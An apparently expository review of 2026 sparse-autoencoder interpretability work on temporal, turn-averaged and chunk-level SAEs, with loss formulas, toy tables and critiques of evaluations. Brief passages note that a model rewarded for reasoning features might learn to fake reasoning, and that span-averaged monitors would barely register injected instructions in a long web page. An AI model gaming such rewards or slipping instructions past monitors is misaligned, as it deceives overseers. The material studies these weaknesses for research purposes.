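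The feature numbers support the same conclusion. If the temporal SAE reserves the usual 20% of its dictionary for the high-level group, that group includes feature 212, which responds to "=", and feature 3,169, which responds to "is". Both are extremely local, so the contrastive loss would have failed to exclude such features even from the part of the dictionary it applies to.

The frozen dictionary also limits what one can conclude about new abilities. The researchers take 13 features that started near zero and grew during training as evidence of reasoning behaviour that the base model lacked. But the dictionary was trained on the final checkpoint and fits that checkpoint best, so it would miss the same behaviour if the base model represented it along slightly different directions. Training a second dictionary on the base model and comparing the two would help distinguish these cases.

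The researchers also used the features to guide training. They gave more weight to tokens followed by larger changes in the reasoning features, and they used feature activity as a substitute reward when all eight attempts at a problem had the same result. The average score over five benchmarks rose to 38.4%, from 36.7% for ordinary training on all problems. Most of that gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, on which the model solved five instead of three. The comparison with ordinary training on hard problems is unreliable, because the scores listed for that training are identical to the base model's scores in another table. All the experiments concern mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The researchers warn that a model rewarded for active reasoning features might learn to write text that only looks like reasoning.

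## Features of a whole span instead of smoothness between neighbours

A feature can describe a passage without being active at every token. Suppose the first 180 tokens of a tenant's letter describe a broken boiler, a leaking roof and two unanswered emails, and the last 20 conclude that the tenant may withhold the rent. The conclusion is a property of the whole argument, and probably the most important one. But the model processes tokens from left to right, so the first 180 activations can contain at most a guess at the conclusion.

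A loss between adjacent tokens does not favour this feature. If the model registers the conclusion only at the final full stop, the feature is active for one token and produces no matching pairs. If it stays active through the last sentence, it still produces only about a tenth as many matching pairs as a "housing" feature that is active throughout the letter. The loss also doesn't compare the conclusion with the reasons for it, because they are many tokens apart.

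Two methods from 2026 assign a single code to each span (a run of consecutive tokens). Both start from the average of the span's activations.

### What an average keeps

For a span of $n$ tokens the average is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t$$

The table shows what happens to five invented signals in a 200-token conversation turn if each signal has its own direction in activation space.

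| Signal | Strength where present | Tokens | Strength in the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of the turn | 2 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Conclusion in the last sentence | 5 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Commas | 4 | 16 | 0.32 |
| One suspicious word | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Alternation between +3 and −3 | 3 | 200 | 0 |

The suspicious word is five times as strong as the subject where it occurs, but only a fortieth as strong when averaged over the span. It would need a strength of 400 to match the subject's average. Commas lose much less strength in the average because they are frequent.

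The average over a span is the constant wave in Tamkin and colleagues' slowest filter. It is an extreme form of slowness, because the code can't change within the span. But it doesn't require any signal to be smooth. A signal of strength 4 on every second token and 0 on the rest has the same average as one of strength 2 throughout.

The plain mean is only one way to combine the activations in a span. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19, including a mean over only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, so that a long text doesn't dilute a short harmful part.

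### Turn-averaged SAEs

In June 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme presented SAEs that reconstruct the average activation over one turn, a single message by the user or the assistant. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* changes only the input of a standard SAE. The researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 128 active on average. The assistant turns supplied 1.58 million averages, compared with 266 million single tokens for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

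The turn-averaged SAE reconstructed averages with a normalised error of 0.097, where 1 is the error of a reconstruction of all zeros. On single tokens its error was 1.8, which is worse than reconstructing every token as zeros. The ordinary SAE had errors of 0.162 on tokens and 0.355 on averages. An average is evidently an unusual input for an SAE trained only on tokens.

A nested version does both jobs with one dictionary:

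$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}}_H\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\bar{x}}_H$ is the average as reconstructed from the first half of the dictionary alone, and $\alpha = 1$. The layout resembles a temporal SAE's, but with a term for reconstructing the average in place of the contrastive loss. The errors were 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, close to those of the two specialised SAEs.

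To compare the features, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the strongest features in each of 2,000 held-out turns. In one test, the model had to pick the right turn out of ten. In another, it judged which of two lists better covered a 24-field summary of the turn, including its topic, tone and intent. A third measure compared the descriptions with the summary by embedding similarity, without a judge.

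| Features | Right turn out of ten | Coverage comparisons won | Embedding similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
| Ordinary, summed over tokens | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |
| Ordinary, maximum over tokens | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |
| Nested, summed over tokens | 70.6% | 31.5% | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum over tokens | 57.3% | 3.4% | 0.640 |

Ordinary features are best at identifying a turn, because a rare word can be enough to single it out, but turn-averaged features describe the turn more fully. The 87.9% coverage result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the judge saw descriptions of the features and not the features themselves. The model that wrote the descriptions saw whole turns for turn-averaged features and individually marked tokens for the others. About 99% of the nested SAE's listed features came from the half trained on averages, but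 with token-style descriptions they lost most comparisons, even to the ordinary SAE. That half is smaller than the turn-averaged dictionary, which may explain some of the gap. The result also depends on how the judge is set up. In a separate check of four configurations, turn-averaged features won between 63% and 83% of comparisons in three and 49% in the fourth.

One turn-averaged feature seems to capture a property of the whole turn, that its answer is wrong, but it may only detect a type of puzzle. The feature is described as "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". It was active on a turn where an assistant had named 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the answer is 88). The ordinary SAE had no feature for the error. The other examples printed for the turn-averaged feature are also wrong answers to the same kind of puzzle, so they don't distinguish between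 the two possibilities. Replacing 95 with 88 and checking whether the feature stays active would help to do so.

### The case against reconstructing tokens

Wang and colleagues attribute surface features to the training target. An SAE that has to reconstruct each token's activation must use some of its limited capacity to represent wording and formatting. Temporal SAEs add a contrastive loss but still have to reconstruct each activation, so Wang and colleagues expect them to have the same problem.

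They cite Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, who show how sparsity can favour a verbal cue over the behaviour that accompanies it. Their simplified activation is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread over $k-1$ other directions, standing for the many ways to phrase the same reasoning. The dictionary has one perpendicular column per direction. With a penalty of $\lambda$ on total strength, the best code shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero.

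With $a = b = 1$, 100 directions of variation and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Each of the other coordinates has a typical size of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.3 removes nearly all of them. By the theorem, at most 0.3% of their expected squared length remains, although together they were as large as the cue at the start.

Experimental results are consistent with this. Ma and colleagues selected features that separated reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of each feature's trigger words into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the inserted words activated 45% to 90% of the selected features.

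However, the theorem doesn't involve tokens or time, so it also applies to an SAE that reconstructs averages. Averaging over 200 tokens shrinks a cue that occurs once, such as a single "wait", to a two-hundredth of its strength, but a cue in every sentence would remain. The theorem thus implies that the problem comes from sparsity, and only indirectly from the choice of tokens as the unit.

### Chunk-level SAEs

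In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested other targets. They cut pairs of adjacent chunks, 32 to 512 tokens long, from documents in the Pile and ran the language model on each chunk separately, so neither chunk's activations contained information from the other. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the two average activations, they trained three SAEs:

- Mean-Chunk encodes $\mu_A$ and reconstructs $\mu_A$.
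- Cross-Chunk encodes $\mu_A$ and predicts $\mu_B$, and the reverse.
- Joint-Chunk encodes $\mu_A$ once, reconstructs $\mu_A$ from the whole dictionary and predicts $\mu_B$ from half of it.

The baselines were a BatchTopK SAE and a temporal SAE. All five used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the same billion tokens, and each had 65,536 features, of which 128 were active on average.

A small conventional network could predict 68% of the variance of one chunk's average from the average of its neighbour. The model had processed the chunks separately, so this similarity can't come from attention carrying information forward. It may reflect shared language, format and style as well as subject.

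A language model then judged 1,000 random features from each dictionary. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function and no surface rule was enough to explain them. The share of high-level features was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk, 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the temporal SAE.

The order was different when Wang and colleagues sorted 2,048 scientific papers by field. For this test, they averaged the token-level SAEs' codes over each paper.

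| SAE | Near neighbours from the same field | Later papers classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk, which averages activations before encoding, did no better here than averaging the codes afterwards. Predicting the neighbour added about three or four percentage points.

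The largest gap, which needs the most caution, was in the test for abandoned plans without cue words. Mean-Chunk recognised 66% of the passages, while both token-level SAEs failed. But Wang and colleagues required the rewritten positive passages to avoid words that had activated those two SAEs, and the negative passages to contain them. They defend this as a realistic test for searches where obvious cues are missing, but they did not do the same with words that activate chunk-level features.

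The combined score averages the detection rate on positive passages and the rejection rate on negative ones, over five kinds of reasoning. A detector that never responds scores 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the temporal SAE 25.9%, so on average both responded more often to negative passages than to positive ones. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored 59% to 64%, which is above 50% but far from reliable.

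### A missing prior or the wrong target?

The shares of high-level features support the argument about targets. Adding a contrastive loss to token reconstruction left the share unchanged, and replacing tokens with averages doubled it. But the sample covered the temporal SAE's whole dictionary, and the contrastive loss acts on only a fifth of it. If the share had risen to 35% in that fifth and fallen to 12% in the rest, the total would still be about 17%. Since the loss mainly sorted features by smoothness in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, it could have sorted them by meaning too. Separate figures for the two groups would show whether it did.

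The temporal baseline also differs from the temporal SAE that Bhalla and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues divide similarities by a temperature of 0.1, and their batches appear to consist of whole chunks instead of shuffled pairs of tokens. A batch of 32,000 tokens would then contain about 80 pairs of chunks, and each token would have several hundred negatives from its own document. At this temperature, a negative with similarity 1 weighs about 22,000 times as much as one with similarity 0. The most similar negatives would mostly come from the same document, so the loss would no longer reward features that represent the document's subject. The baseline may therefore be weaker than the original method.

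There is evidence for both explanations. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a more distant one, the codes were much better for identifying the source text, although the SAE still reconstructed single tokens. Changing the prior can therefore change a dictionary considerably even if the reconstruction target stays the same.

Features of a larger unit do not necessarily capture its meaning, however. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compress each step of a mathematical solution into one sparse code. They train a decoder to write out the step's text from the code and the preceding steps, so the code holds a lot of information about the wording. On the GSM8K dataset, probes on these codes predicted the length of a step with an error of about 2, compared with 26 for probes on combined token-level codes. They judged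 whether a step was correct with 79% to 81% accuracy, compared with 74%, but had no advantage on a second dataset.

Cross-Chunk doesn't separate the two explanations, because predicting a neighbour is itself a temporal prior: it rewards whatever adjacent passages share. Mean-Chunk has no link between passages, but it changes the input and the target together. Two further SAEs would help:

- One would encode a single token and predict the average of a neighbouring passage. If its features were as high-level as Cross-Chunk's, the fault would lie in the target and not in the small input.
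- The other would reconstruct passage averages with a contrastive loss between neighbouring passages. If it matched Cross-Chunk, a prior would be enough, and the SAE could go on reconstructing its own input.

Neither span-level study includes these conditions, and the turn-averaged one doesn't use a temporal SAE as a baseline. So far, the results show that the target matters, but not that a better prior would fail.

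### Losing the token

A span-level feature has one strength for the whole span, so it can't show which word activated it. This is partly an advantage for someone tracing a model's behaviour, because an attribution graph, which estimates how features affect each other and the output, would have about 5,000 possible nodes for a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, compared with 128,000 for token-level features. But the estimated effects matched the results of actual interventions less closely for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones. Losing the location is more serious for a monitor. Ten words of injected instructions in a long web page would barely change the average, and a feature that did respond couldn't show where they were.

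Researchers also have to choose where spans begin and end. Chat turns have ready-made boundaries, but if an assistant refuses and then complies within one turn, the average mixes both and loses their order. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) averages over sentences, because sentences in a chain of reasoning tend to have distinct functions. In a dictionary of only 15 features, 93% reappeared across random seeds, far more than in the large dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionary's small size, so it is weak evidence about the effect of averaging.

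The same feature could be active in a short turn and inactive in a long one. In a ten-token answer, the suspicious word from the earlier table would have a strength of 1.0 instead of 0.05. The Anthropic researchers also tried their SAE on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the usual training length. In two hand-picked cases it listed more relevant subjects than the ordinary SAE, but the list for a paper on rendering grass in computer graphics wrongly included "video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations".

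The best way to combine tokens depends on the concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in sentences, and the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content. The nested SAE partly avoids this choice because it keeps a strength for every token while half of its dictionary learns from averages. Its features also accounted for more of the model's computation in attribution graphs than the other two SAEs' features did.
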